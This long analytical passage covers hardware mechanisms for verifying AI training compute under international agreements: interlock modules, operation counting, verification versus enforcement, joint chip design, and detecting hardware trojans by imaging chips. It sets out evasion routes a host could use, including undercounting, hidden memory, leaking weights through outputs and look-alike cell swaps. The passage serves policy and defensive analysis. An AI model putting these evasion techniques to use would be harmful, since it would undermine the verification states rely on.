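Dedicated circuits might reduce these costs. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that operators would tolerate a cost increase of one or two per cent ordinarily, five per cent to satisfy regulations and 20 per cent with high-level support. An interlock that covers NVLink therefore looks affordable under a treaty, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that it would also be a single point of failure.

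The interlock appeals to inspectors because they can treat the accelerator as a black box and concentrate on a smaller chip with a published design, which could stay much the same from one accelerator to the next. If the module were firmware on the accelerator, they would have to authenticate a secret design with billions of transistors, and start again with each new generation.

That chip would still be far more complicated than anything nuclear inspectors have accepted. Petrie and Aarne would like the guarantee processor to double-check the work of one of the 192 main computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell accelerator, store months of logs, and handle or control encryption at 800 gigabits per second or more. The Princeton warhead detector needed only a processor from the 1970s. Petrie and Aarne say less computing power could be workable, and an inspector has good reason to push for less.

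A separate guarantee processor also makes it easier for the host to divert accelerators before anyone attaches a module. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues suggested pairing the two cryptographically, so that an accelerator would not run without its own guarantee processor. But the accelerator has to enforce this pairing, and a host that makes its own accelerators could build some that run without a guarantee processor.

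### Counting operations across many accelerators

Limits on training usually cap the number of arithmetic operations that go into a model. Large training runs spread this work over thousands of accelerators that constantly exchange results, which makes it easy to count the same work twice. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends its result to B, which performs another 1,000 and sends the new result back. B reports a total of 3,000. If A adds that to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although the two accelerators performed only 3,000 operations.

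Petrie and Aarne avoid this by having each module keep a separate entry for every accelerator whose work could have influenced the data it holds. The procedure has four steps:

1. The operator switches each accelerator off for long enough to erase its memory, then on again.
2. Each module gives its accelerator a new session number and sets its count to zero.
3. Whenever an accelerator sends data to another, its module attaches its entire log.
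4. The receiving module adds any accelerators that are new to it. For those already in its log, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

In the example, A has one entry of 2,000 for itself and one of 1,000 for B, which add up to the correct total. If B's result reaches A again by another route, A recognises the session number and does not count the result twice.

An entry takes about 28 bytes, so a log covering a million accelerators would be roughly 30 megabytes. A log for the 100,000 accelerators in the running case would be about 3 megabytes, which a network card could send in around 30 microseconds. This is little data compared with the gigabytes accelerators typically exchange, though sending it could slow short, frequent messages. A full record of the computation would be much harder to manage. Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would grow by a gigabyte every second if 100,000 accelerators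 each ran ten small programs per second and each program took a kilobyte to describe.

Because the module must attach its log before it finishes sending the data, the accelerator could do more work in the meantime and slip the results into the end of the message. The module therefore declares a count slightly higher than the true one and stops the transmission if the accelerator exceeds the declared count.

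Data from outside the cluster is a bigger loophole. The host could stop a run just below the limit, save the model and feed it, disguised as training data, into a supposedly new run. To prevent this, the module could record a hash of all incoming data and later require confirmation from an auditor who had inspected the same data. Alternatively, it could accept only data that had existed for some time. In Petrie and Aarne's example, modules stop any run at 10^26 operations and impose a three-month delay. The limit is about two and a half times the computation Meta used to train its largest Llama 3 model. To reach 10^27 operations this way, a host would need ten restarts, which would take at least 30 months.

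The count can still miss work that contributed to a model. It may leave out failed attempts at producing training examples, because the accelerators never send them on. The host could also train several specialised networks separately, each below the limit, and later combine them into a system that passes each question to the right network. Petrie and colleagues expect such a system to perform worse than a single large model, and suggest setting the limits low enough to account for this method.

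The procedure also gives a single corrupted module a lot of power, because every other module accepts the logs it receives. The weights of a model with 405 billion parameters take up about 810 gigabytes and could pass through one network card in about eight seconds. If the module on that card replaced the attached log with an almost empty one, the next run would start its count from nearly zero. Hiding a large run completely would take thousands of corrupted modules, but one might be enough to make a single forbidden run look like several permitted ones. The inspector could make this harder by comparing how much data each module reports sending and receiving, since the uncorrupted modules on either side would have recorded the transfer.

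### What an untrusted accelerator could hide

Petrie and Aarne write that an interlock allows robust verification without trust in the accelerator's internal operation. This claim holds better for communication than for computation. If the host built an accelerator that hid results inside innocent-looking messages to other accelerators, the count would still be right, because the module attaches its log to every message, whatever the message contains.

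Computation inside the accelerator is harder to check. The counting procedure relies on each module having an accurate count of the operations its own accelerator has performed. Petrie and Aarne suggest reading the accelerator's performance counters, scanning the programs it receives or estimating the number from its power consumption. But the host could build counters that undercount, or store a hidden program in the accelerator so that it never passes through the interlock. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues acknowledged that an accelerator's reports might not be fully trustworthy if its design is secret or too complicated to check. They thought the module could at least rely on its own clock and the data passing through it.

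Those two sources are enough for a cautious estimate. The module could assume that the accelerator had run at top speed the whole time, which would give the most operations it could have performed. But an honest host would then look busier than it was, and might have to provide other evidence that its accelerators had been idle or answering users' questions. The estimate would be too low, however, if the host had added undeclared arithmetic circuits. Extra circuits use power and take up space, so a power meter or an inspector who opened the chip might detect them.

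The host's software could also declare each operation, and the guarantee processor could repeat a random sample. If one per cent of the declared results were false, a sample of 500 would include at least one of them more than 99 per cent of the time. But this check would miss a secret computation, because the host would not declare it. The guarantee processor also needs to read the accelerator's memory to repeat a calculation, and a rigged accelerator might return false contents.

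The counting procedure has a less obvious weakness in its first step, where the operator switches the accelerator off to erase its memory. A host could add hidden memory that keeps its contents without power. The 810 gigabytes of weights, spread over the 16,000 chips that Meta used, come to about 50 megabytes per chip. Each accelerator could save its share at the end of one run and reload it at the start of the next, and the interlock would not detect this because the data never left the accelerator.

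An accelerator could also leak secret data through permitted outputs, by hiding small pieces of the weights in the answers a model has to send to its users. At one megabyte per second across the whole data centre, leaking all 810 gigabytes of weights would take a little over nine days. Limits on output would slow this down but could not stop it entirely. An accelerator with any other way to communicate, such as a hidden radio transmitter, could bypass the interlock, so the secure enclosure has to block every other route.

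The inspector therefore still has to examine the accelerator, but the interlock makes the remaining questions about it easier to answer. Extra arithmetic circuits and 50 megabytes of hidden memory are large compared with the few gates that could corrupt a signing circuit, so an inspector might find them by taking apart a small number of accelerators. The guarantee processor still needs the most detailed examination.

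### Reporting violations or preventing them

The same hardware can either report what the accelerator does or stop it from breaking the rules. A module that only verifies lets the host violate the agreement and face the consequences. A tamper-evident enclosure is enough for this kind of module, and the host can install updates voluntarily because each signed report shows which version of the rules it refers to.

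Enforcement is more demanding because a host that breaks the agreement openly no longer needs to hide its attempts to defeat the modules. Petrie and Aarne expect that such a state might assign thousands of experts to find a flaw, which it could then exploit on every accelerator it owned. They therefore want an enforcing module to disable the accelerator permanently before an attacker can remove the controls.

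The module also needs a way to stop an accelerator against its owner's wishes. The host controls the cables into its own data centres and could block a remote command to stop. The accelerator therefore has to stop by default, and run only while it holds a valid licence that the authorities renew from time to time. Petrie and colleagues call this the only reliable form of remote off-switch. Licences can also force updates by specifying the oldest version of the rules an accelerator may use. If each licence lasted three months, a host could ignore a new rule for up to three months.

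This gives the host a good reason to fear enforcement. If both states had to sign each licence, the inspector could shut down all 100,000 accelerators within three months by refusing to sign. It would not need a hidden backdoor or evidence of a violation, and it could threaten a shutdown in a dispute unrelated to AI. Letting the host sign alone would remove this threat, but it would also remove the enforcement. If a majority of a larger group could issue licences, no single rival could shut the accelerators down, but the host would still need other states' permission to use its own chips.

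One possible compromise is a basic set of rules that nobody can revoke. These would let accelerators keep running in small clusters, or run approved models, after a licence expired. Petrie and Aarne say it is hard to decide how much the rules should allow. If the rules allow too much, enforcement achieves little, and if they allow too little, the host has almost no protection. Nobody could force the host to repair a security flaw in the basic rules either. A host could also lock its own accelerators to a rule for a fixed period that it could not shorten. Such commitments need no outside authority, but somebody has to renew them before they expire.

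Agreeing only to verification does not completely remove the host's worry. An interlock on the data path can physically block data, so a later firmware update could turn a reporting module into an enforcing one. The host could require its own signature on every update. Or it could ask for a simpler module that reads a copy of the data and cannot block the traffic, though such a module could not encrypt the traffic either.

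If the host builds the modules, verification seems a better choice than enforcement. A state that can manufacture its own AI chips could escape enforcement by making new ones without modules, as Petrie and colleagues acknowledge, and it could hide a bypass in the modules it does make. The inspector would therefore gain less from enforcement than if the modules were made elsewhere, but the host would still have to fear a shutdown.

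### Development times, funding and prototypes

The 2024 memo predicted that a coordinated effort could demonstrate compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. It also expected one or more funders to open calls soon, though it was not itself a call for funding. In the same month, Petrie and colleagues reported that work was under way on a proof of concept made from ordinary components. Each unit would cost less than $5,000, mostly for the AI processor, and the device was not meant to satisfy all the security requirements.

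By April 2025, according to Petrie and Aarne, a prototype took high-resolution measurements of an accelerator's power consumption. Power readings are difficult to falsify without physical changes and can help to identify the type of work, but they do not show what data the accelerator exchanged. A power meter therefore does much less than an interlock in a secure enclosure.

Petrie and Aarne proposed a programme costing $10 million to $100 million to develop a working version. Its four projects would be a tamper-evident enclosure, a guarantee processor for network cards, a system for logging computations and software for checking the logs. Their estimates for the four add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years, not including the work of combining them. They thought deployment could take two to four years if integration went smoothly.

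A module built into the accelerator itself would take longer. They estimated one to four years to change all the leading designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace the old ones at the frontier of AI development. If manufacturers had begun in April 2025, the process would finish between the end of 2028 and early 2033. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a similar estimate of 18 months to four years to develop hardware mechanisms and another four years to deploy them widely.

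In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues gave a longer estimate of six to ten years for custom chips good enough for verification, which would mean 2032 at the earliest. Their estimate includes formal checks of the design, manufacturing, certification and installation across whole clusters. They are also promoting an alternative, a cryptographic method that they think could reach a deployable proof of concept in about three years, but their range for custom chips overlaps with the upper end of Petrie and Aarne's. Most of the difference may come from how much checking each estimate includes. An inspector who has to trust chips made by the host would want all of the checking in the longer estimate.

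Petrie and Aarne aimed for modules ready for large-scale use by 2027, but that target now looks out of reach. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues wrote in 2026 that no technical method yet existed for checking developers' claims about training, and Cankaya and colleagues still listed tamper-proof enclosures and monitoring chips in accelerator memory as proposals. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think an open design like flexHEG might take even longer than other custom chips, because states would first have to agree on the design.

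## Designing the module jointly and publishing the design

Once two states have agreed what the module should do, someone has to turn the specification into a circuit, firmware and an enclosure. Aarne and Petrie expect an international body to begin with an interim standard that is better than nothing, built from existing technology. For the permanent standard, the body could vet an existing design or draw up a new one with engineers from both sides. It could also combine parts from rival blocs so that neither bloc has to trust the other's parts.

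### Vetting an old design or drawing up a new one

The main advantage of using an existing design is speed. Companies already sell security processors and tamper-resistant casings, and some are adapting them to AI chips for commercial reasons. If a crisis suddenly made an agreement possible, governments could examine these products much sooner than they could invent replacements.

Aarne and Petrie doubt that commercial products would pass. Chip companies rush to release products before their competitors do, so they usually compromise on security testing, and few buyers can judge how secure the products are. The designers also planned for attackers weaker than a state. Manufacturers often build the security functions so deeply into their own processors that a government could not easily require other companies to copy only those functions.

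An open-source design from a non-profit project avoids most of these problems, but its original authors could still have hidden a weakness in it. Aarne and Petrie think a detailed international review could probably deal with this worry. They also think a sufficiently suspicious state might accept only a new design, because its own engineers would then be present for every decision and could object before anyone built on it.

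Creating a new design takes longer than using an existing one, and each side reveals information by taking part. For example, an engineer who rejects a proposed sensor reveals something about how their government would attack it. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest choosing between a new and an existing design for each part. They think the guarantee processor's logic and firmware could probably come from existing designs, while the enclosure may need a new one.

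### OpenTitan, Caliptra and seL4

Aarne and Petrie name three open projects as promising examples, and think a module might use them directly. One is OpenTitan, a small security chip that checks a computer's firmware at start-up and protects its cryptographic keys. Google and the British non-profit lowRISC lead the project, which publishes the circuit description, the firmware and the tests. Its engineers checked the design mostly by simulation, and used formal proofs for selected blocks. In 2025, researchers proved that a close relative of OpenTitan's processor core follows its instruction-set specification. By 2026 the chip was shipping in Chromebooks, so the design has also been mass-produced. But some memory blocks and analogue parts, such as sensors, come from suppliers who do not publish their designs.

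Caliptra, from AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, is a block that manufacturers build into larger chips, including AI accelerators. It measures the firmware the chip loads and signs the result, which is close to what a governance module has to do. The security firm NCC Group reviewed an early version in 2023. In 2025, two researchers extracted a secret key from the project's published circuit for quantum-resistant signatures by measuring its power consumption. Publication helped them find the flaw, but reading the code for logical errors would not have revealed it, because the flaw was in the circuit's physical behavior.

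The strongest proof is of seL4, a microkernel (the innermost part of an operating system) that decides what memory each program can use. It was also central to HACMS, the project Dalrymple cited. In 2009, Klein and colleagues proved that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code do exactly what a mathematical specification requires, whatever the input. Later work extended the proof to the compiled program on some processors and showed that the kernel can keep programs from reading each other's data. The original proof took about 20 person-years, including developing the tools, while writing the kernel took about two.

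All of this assumes that the underlying processor works correctly, which an inspector doubts when the host made it. The three projects also don't cover the parts specific to a governance module, such as the circuits that count operations and merge logs from other modules, so those would need their own proofs. All three projects have links to the United States, since DARPA funded HACMS. A Chinese host might therefore insist on a new design even if its engineers found nothing wrong with the old ones.

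### A weakness in plain sight

Publishing a design lets the other side read it, but does not guarantee that anybody has read it carefully or that the published version is the one in use. In 2024 a developer who had spent more than two years earning trust within xz, an open-source compression project, put a backdoor into it. The script that activated the backdoor was in the packaged release but not in the source code that people normally browse. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered the backdoor after noticing that remote logins were taking about half a second longer than usual. A chip can also differ from its published design, and this is harder to rule out, because even a perfect drawing cannot show whether the host's factory followed it.

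A design can also contain a weakness that stays hidden when every line is public. The best-known suspected case is Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating random numbers that the American standards agency NIST published in 2006. It uses an elliptic curve, a set of points that a computer can easily multiply by a whole number, although working backwards to find the number is infeasible. The standard specifies two points, *P* and *Q*, and the generator holds a secret number *s*. It works as follows:

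1. It calculates *sQ* and outputs most of the digits of that point's first coordinate.
2. It calculates *sP* and uses that point's first coordinate as the next secret number.

An observer who sees the output cannot normally work out the next secret number. But if whoever chose the points knows a number *d* such that *P* = *dQ*, they can multiply the point behind the output by *d* to get *d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*, which reveals the next secret number and with it all later output. The generator leaves out 16 bits of each output, so the attacker has to try up to 65,536 possibilities and compare them with the next output, which an ordinary computer can do quickly.

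Two Microsoft researchers, Shumow and Ferguson, pointed this out in 2007. They could not say whether anyone knew *d*, and finding it from the published points is infeasible. NIST withdrew the method in 2014, after leaked documents increased suspicion of the National Security Agency (NSA). Aarne and Petrie still describe the NSA's role as speculation. In 2015 the network company Juniper disclosed that somebody had altered its products, and researchers found that the changes included a different *Q*, so one state can end up exploiting a weakness that another planted.

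A governance module needs random numbers for its signing key, so a weakness in the standard for generating them could undermine every report. Proving that the circuit implements the standard correctly would not protect against this.

### Making each side explain its choices

As a remedy, Aarne and Petrie propose that the designers justify every choice to the other side. A choice that has no advantage over the alternatives for the module's agreed purpose suggests an ulterior motive. Dual_EC_DRBG would have failed this test because the standard did not show how the point *Q* was generated.

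For arbitrary numbers like *Q*, generating the number jointly is better than explaining how it was chosen. Each state picks a random number and publishes the number's hash, which commits the state to the number without revealing it. Both then reveal their numbers, check them against the hashes and combine them to generate *Q*. Neither can steer the result, because each commits to its number before seeing the other's.

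Most choices in a chip are not arbitrary in this way, and a clever designer can find a respectable reason for a bad one. This is easy even with numbers. In 2014 the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein and colleagues generated more than a million elliptic curves from famous constants by procedures that all looked natural. If one curve in a million had a secret weakness, a designer could search for it and then present the procedure as an innocent choice. Agreeing on the procedure before anyone can test the results would prevent this.

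The host can give a true reason for a design choice and still have a hidden purpose. Suppose it argues that the module's voltage sensor should tolerate fairly large fluctuations, because false alarms would disable expensive accelerators. The inspector has to take this argument seriously. But the same tolerance might let an attacker skip a security check by briefly disturbing the power supply. If only the host knows how to carry out that attack, the inspector will not learn of it by discussing the design.

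A defence can be mistaken for a backdoor if its designers won't explain it. This happened with DES, an American encryption standard of the 1970s. The NSA had influenced the design, and for years outsiders were suspicious of its unexplained tables of numbers. The tables protected against an attack that IBM's designers and the NSA knew about but academic cryptographers had not yet discovered, and the designers kept quiet to avoid revealing it. (The NSA's other reported influence, a short key, did make DES weaker.) A state that helps to design a module may likewise have honest reasons that it refuses to disclose. The inspector can insist on replacing anything the host will not explain, but then the module may lose some of its best defences.

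Justification therefore seems most useful for removing unexplained features, and least useful against an attack that only one side knows about. It would still make it harder for a host to hide a weakness, because the host would need an innocent explanation that held up through years of questions from specialists.

### Checking the layout against the design

An inspector has to check that the layout sent to the foundry matches the text that people reviewed. Chip companies already have tools to check most of the steps between the two, because accidental errors are expensive.

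Formal verification compares the text with the specification. If the pattern of data that triggers a hidden switch is 64 bits long, there are about 1.8 × 10^19 possibilities, and testing them all at a billion per second would take 585 years. A formal proof covers all of them at once. It shows that in every possible state, the count rises by exactly the number of operations that the circuit detected. But each proof covers only the property that someone specified, so this one does not show whether another part of the circuit leaks the model's weights. To rule that out, the host would want a separate proof that the module's outputs do not depend on the secret data, except through the agreed report.

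The next step is to check that the netlist of gates has the same logic as the text. Equivalence checkers do this by matching the memory cells in the two versions and proving that the logic between those cells gives the same result for every input. Equivalence checkers for custom chips have been sold for longer than the FPGA tools that Brotz found lacking, though their makers built them to find mistakes rather than sabotage.

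Circuit extraction then derives a new netlist from the layout. Software finds the places where shapes on different layers form transistors and traces the metal that connects them. If the extracted netlist matches the original, the layout contains the intended circuit. The comparison can still miss changes that affect a chip's physical behaviour but not its logic, such as a wire placed to leak a signal into a neighbouring wire.

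Each state could also rebuild the layout with its own tools. If both use the same program and settings, the files should ideally be identical, and a match would show that nobody altered the file afterwards. But a doctored program would defeat this check. If they use different programs, the layouts will differ, so the two sides would have to compare the logic instead of the files. It would be simpler for either side to draw the layout and for both to check it with their own extraction and equivalence tools. They would then have to trust the checking tools, but not the program that drew the layout.

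Finding tools that both sides trust may take work, since American companies dominate the market for chip design software. In 2025 the United States blocked sales of that software to China for several weeks, which gave China another reason to develop its own. Open-source tools exist for every step, but designers have used them less on advanced chips.

Foundries create a further obstacle by keeping parts of the layout secret. A chip designer usually builds with ready-made cells and memory blocks, and may receive only their outlines, which the foundry fills in just before manufacture. An inspector who checked such a layout would not see what those cells and blocks contain. The host would have to disclose the contents, including details of its manufacturing process that it might prefer to keep from a rival. Some foundries have published complete kits for older processes, which would be enough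 for a simple module but probably not for one that has to encrypt 800 gigabits per second.

### Why physical defences are harder to review

Logic is suited to being checked after it is designed because a digital circuit has a finite number of states and a precise specification. Reviewers can sometimes determine for certain whether any input makes the circuit misbehave, and it then matters much less who wrote the design or why.

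An enclosure has no such list of inputs. An attacker might drill through it, freeze it, dissolve it, aim a laser at it or try something the reviewers have never heard of. Tests can show only that the enclosure withstood the attacks the reviewers tried. Aarne and Petrie describe physical protection as a much less established science than cryptography, with little scope for formal proof. They conclude that subtle weaknesses may be even harder to spot in physical protection, and that close collaboration on a new design may matter most for the enclosure.

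The guarantee processor can also have correct logic and still leak secrets through its physical behavior. The power measurements that exposed Caliptra's key came from a circuit whose logic was public, and a formal proof of that logic would not have covered the circuit's power use. Reusing existing logic can save the two states a lot of work, but they would still have to test how it behaves in the particular chip and enclosure they choose.

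### Keys, firmware and reference values from an untrusted designer

Even a sound circuit needs a secret key and approved firmware before it can produce a believable report, and whoever supplies these can undermine everything else. Baker and colleagues, at the American research institute RAND, list untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for features built into AI chips. They want dedicated open-source designs, thoroughly vetted by experts, for secure boot, tamper-proofing and Confidential Computing, which protects data from the machine's operator while the chip is using it. They consider comparing a scanned layout with the written design an open research problem. Until researchers make substantial progress on such problems, they expect that states could evade the technical methods they review. They also warn that insecure AI chips may need replacing, which would be expensive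 for a host with 100,000 of them.

The signing key needs the most care. The host could keep copies of any keys that its factory loaded into the modules. If each module generated its own key instead, the host could rig the random number generator, which it also built, to produce keys that look random but come from a short list. This once happened by accident in open-source software. A mistaken change to the Debian operating system left it able to generate only about 33,000 different keys of a given type and length, and the flaw lasted from 2006 to 2008 even though the code was public.

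Caliptra lets a chip's owner add random data after manufacture, and the chip derives a further key from it. This protects the owner if somebody copied the original secret at the factory. A similar feature could partly solve the problem in the running case. The inspector and the host could each add a secret number to every module, and the module would derive its key from both, so neither state would know the key.

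The inspector would still have to confirm that the circuit used the inspector's number. After the modules had published their public keys, the inspector could pick some at random, and both states could reveal their numbers for those modules. Anyone could then recalculate the keys, and a mismatch would show that the circuit had not computed the key from those numbers. The parties would scrap the chosen modules or give them new numbers. This check would catch a factory that ignored the inspector's number in many modules, but not a circuit that used the number correctly and later leaked it to the host.

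The inspector also needs its own list of valid public keys, and should add each key only when the physical module is present. If the host kept the list, it could include keys for modules that do not exist. A program on an ordinary computer could then sign reports that appear to come from those modules.

Requiring both states to sign every firmware update protects only the updates. The code that checks those signatures is usually part of the silicon and can't be changed later, so both sides have to review it before manufacture. They also have to decide what happens to the test modes that factories use to find faulty chips. OpenTitan locks its test functions before the chip goes into use, but anyone with a secret code can reopen them to investigate a failure. If the host had that code, it might be able to get past the other protections, but if nobody had it, engineers would find it much harder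 to tell whether a module had failed because of a defect or tampering.

When a module starts, it reports a hash of its firmware, and the inspector compares this with a reference value. If the host supplied the reference value, a match would show only that the module runs whatever the host says it should. The inspector therefore has to compile the agreed source code independently and calculate the hash itself, as nuclear inspectors wanted to do with detector software. The two compilations must also produce identical files, which developers can achieve but have to plan for.

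### When one state specifies the feature alone

The dispute over tracking exported AI chips shows what can happen without joint design. American law restricts which chips companies may sell to China, but smugglers evade the restrictions. In May 2025, members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to check where exported chips are.

In the most demanding version, a chip answers a message from a server at a known place and signs its reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply takes 10 milliseconds to come back, the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. Real networks are slower, so the estimate is rough. The check fails if somebody copies the chip's key to a computer nearer the server. Aarne and Petrie suggest a similar feature for flexHEG modules, so a treaty signed by both states could also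 include it.

China objected before the bill had become law. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in the H20, an accelerator Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with the export rules. The regulator pointed to the American lawmakers' demands for tracking and to claims that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. It asked the company for an explanation and evidence. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors for remote access or control. Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in a blog post that such features would be a gift to hackers and should not exist.

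The regulator published no technical evidence with its complaint. It may have had commercial motives too, since China wants its companies to buy domestic chips. But Nvidia could not settle the matter by denying that the H20 had a backdoor, because the chip's design is secret and the company answers to the government that Beijing suspects. A public design would have let Chinese engineers look for one, though they would still have had to check that the chips matched the design.

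The chip industry has been inconsistent about what is possible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

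In December 2025, Nvidia described software for monitoring fleets of its chips as an optional service that customers would install themselves. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that AI-focused cloud companies outside the United States will now have to use a tool called Fleet Intelligence, which verifies the identity and location of Nvidia's products for audits by the US Commerce Department. A host that fears a reporting module will later acquire new powers could cite this change as an example.

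The Chip Security Act was close to passing in early December 2026. When reports emerged in July that the Senate would add it and two other export bills to the annual defence bill, the Chinese embassy protested. In the statement quoted by Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, the embassy accused Washington of politicising trade and did not mention backdoors. On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, signalled support for the bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The same day, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Scott's committee that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. Congress had not yet released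 the final text of the defence bill, but it could appear within days, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

The Chip Security Act may not require new hardware. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would also accept software or periodic on-site audits. The Commerce Department would have up to a year after enactment to require one of these mechanisms for exported chips.

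The dispute is a harsher test than a treaty would be, because China never accepted the export rules that tracking would enforce. Two states that both wanted an AI agreement would have more reason to find a module acceptable. But the Chinese regulator complained before any law required tracking, and about a chip that the United States wanted only to track, not to disable. A module that could also block an accelerator would probably meet more suspicion, even if the host made it in its own factory, unless the host's engineers had helped design it from the start.

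## Checking that fabricated chips match the published design

After both states approve a layout, the host's foundry makes the chips, and the inspector must check whether they match it. The most direct way is to take some chips apart and photograph their circuits. Laboratories already do this to study competitors' products and find the causes of faults, but they usually lack the layout and have to work out the whole circuit from the photographs. An inspector who helped design the module has an easier task, because the layout shows what should be at every point on the chip.

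### Taking a chip apart

Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 187 papers on recovering circuits from finished hardware. A complete examination of a chip goes roughly like this:

1. Technicians remove the package, usually by dissolving the plastic in acid, to reach the die, the piece of silicon that carries the circuit.
2. They cut through one copy and look at the cut edge, which shows the material and thickness of each layer.
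3. They delayer another copy, removing one layer at a time by polishing, chemical etching or a beam of ions. The surface has to stay flat, and they have to stop at the right depth, because going too far damages the next layer.
4. They photograph each newly exposed layer with a scanning electron microscope, which sweeps a beam of electrons across the surface. The microscope covers only a small area at a time, so a layer takes many overlapping pictures.
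5. Software stitches the pictures of each layer together and lines up the layers.
6. Other software identifies the transistors, the wires and the vias (the vertical connections between layers), and works out which logic gates they form and how these connect.

Small errors accumulate during the process. Leftover material from one layer can blur the picture of the next, and a speck of dust can look like a missing wire. Some damage is irreversible, so Karadağ and colleagues conclude that perfect results require several copies of the same chip. The software for the last step also needs adjusting for each manufacturing process, although *SAMSEM* (Paar, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more general program for recognising metal wires.

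An inspector who has the layout can check part of a chip by photographing only one layer. Designers build digital circuits mostly from standard cells, ready-made blocks that each perform a simple function such as AND or NOT. The transistors in these cells are at the bottom of the chip, beneath all the wiring, so technicians can reach them directly by grinding and etching the chip from the back. Software can then check whether each cell in the photographs matches the layout. This method does not reveal the wiring higher up.

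### Forty planted changes

Puschner, Kison and colleagues tested the shortcut on four chips in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023) and published the images, layouts and software. The chips came from successive generations of manufacturing, called 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for smaller features.

One of the researchers had designed the chips and still had the layouts. Nobody could add a trojan to a finished chip, so the "red team" altered the layouts so that each chip differed from its layout in ten places. Four of the changes imitated an extra cell where the layout showed only filler, and six imitated a cell that had been replaced by another. The "blue team" then searched for the differences without knowing where they were. It looked for vias in places that should contain filler, and compared every other cell with a reference image of the same cell type.

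| Process | Cells on the chip | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes, and all three misses were on the 28 nm chip. An analyst would have to check each of the 517 false alarms, a small number among 3.4 million cells. Debris or dust affected 161 cells. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, a single speck or hair on the 28 nm chip can hide a whole row of cells. The researchers expected cleaner rooms and microscopes made for photographing chips to help. An inspector could also look at the same spot on a second copy of the chip.

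This was an encouraging result for a university laboratory. But the red team chose which cells to replace at random, so most of the replacements probably looked quite different from the originals. A host would choose replacements that are harder to tell apart from the originals.

### Cells that look alike

The misses at 28 nm may have happened because the images were too poor, in which case a better microscope would help, or because some cells look alike however good the image is. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) reexamines the same images to find out which.

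They recorded only the positions of the vias in the picture. To remove noise, they combined 50 examples of each type of cell into one pattern. They then scored each pair of types by the share of the two cells' vias that had no match in the other cell. For example, if two cells have 16 vias in total and 12 match, the score is 4/16, or 0.25. A score of 0 means the patterns are identical.

With this method, Dorschel and colleagues found all 24 replaced cells. False alarms fell from 136 to 30 at 90 nm and from 343 to 91 at 28 nm, but rose from 11 to 16 at 40 nm. At 65 nm they rose from 6 to more than 5,000 because the software misidentified bright spots in the images as vias. The older method had already found every change on that chip, so an inspector could use whichever method suits the images.

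The method may still miss some changes, even though it found all 24 in this test. A method that missed one change in ten would still find all 24 about 8 per cent of the time, and the changes were still the random ones from 2023. Dorschel and colleagues therefore also looked for the replacements that would be hardest to see. In all four cell libraries, they found cells with different functions that looked the same or nearly the same. The 28 nm library had five pairs with identical via patterns, and the 90 and 40 nm libraries had one each. The closest pair in the 65 nm library scored 0.03. In most of these pairs, one cell outputs the opposite of the other.

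Both explanations were partly right. The 28 nm pictures were worse, and the cells were also more alike, with an average score of 0.5 compared with about 0.63 to 0.65 for the older processes. Dorschel and colleagues predict that newer processes will be worse still, though they had only one library from each generation.

Dorschel and colleagues altered the layout of Ibex, the open-source processor core that OpenTitan uses, by swapping two look-alike cells in a 28 nm version and three in a 65 nm version. These swaps made the processor treat every program as if it had full privileges, including access to secret keys. The researchers did not manufacture the chip. A tester would detect such a crude change as soon as they ran a program that the processor should have refused. A change that stayed inactive until triggered would require many more swapped cells, which would give the inspector more to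 find.

### Banning the look-alikes

Engineers can avoid this confusion by designing the chip without the cells that cause it. Chip design software lets them exclude cells from a library, and the remaining cells can usually be combined in several ways to build the same logic. Dorschel and colleagues excluded nine types of cell from their 28 nm design, which covered all five identical pairs. The chip became 0.013 per cent larger, and its speed and power use worsened by less than 0.05 per cent.

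The host's foundry could still substitute banned cells when it makes the chip. But those cells would now look different from every cell in the approved layout, so the substitution would be visible in the images.

This remedy suits a joint design particularly well. The two states already have to agree on a layout, and either can check by computer that it contains no banned cell. Each library needs to be analyzed only once. The burden is so small that a host could hardly give a technical reason for refusing. The states could go further and agree on a library in which no two types of cell share a via pattern, as Dorschel and colleagues recommend to manufacturers.

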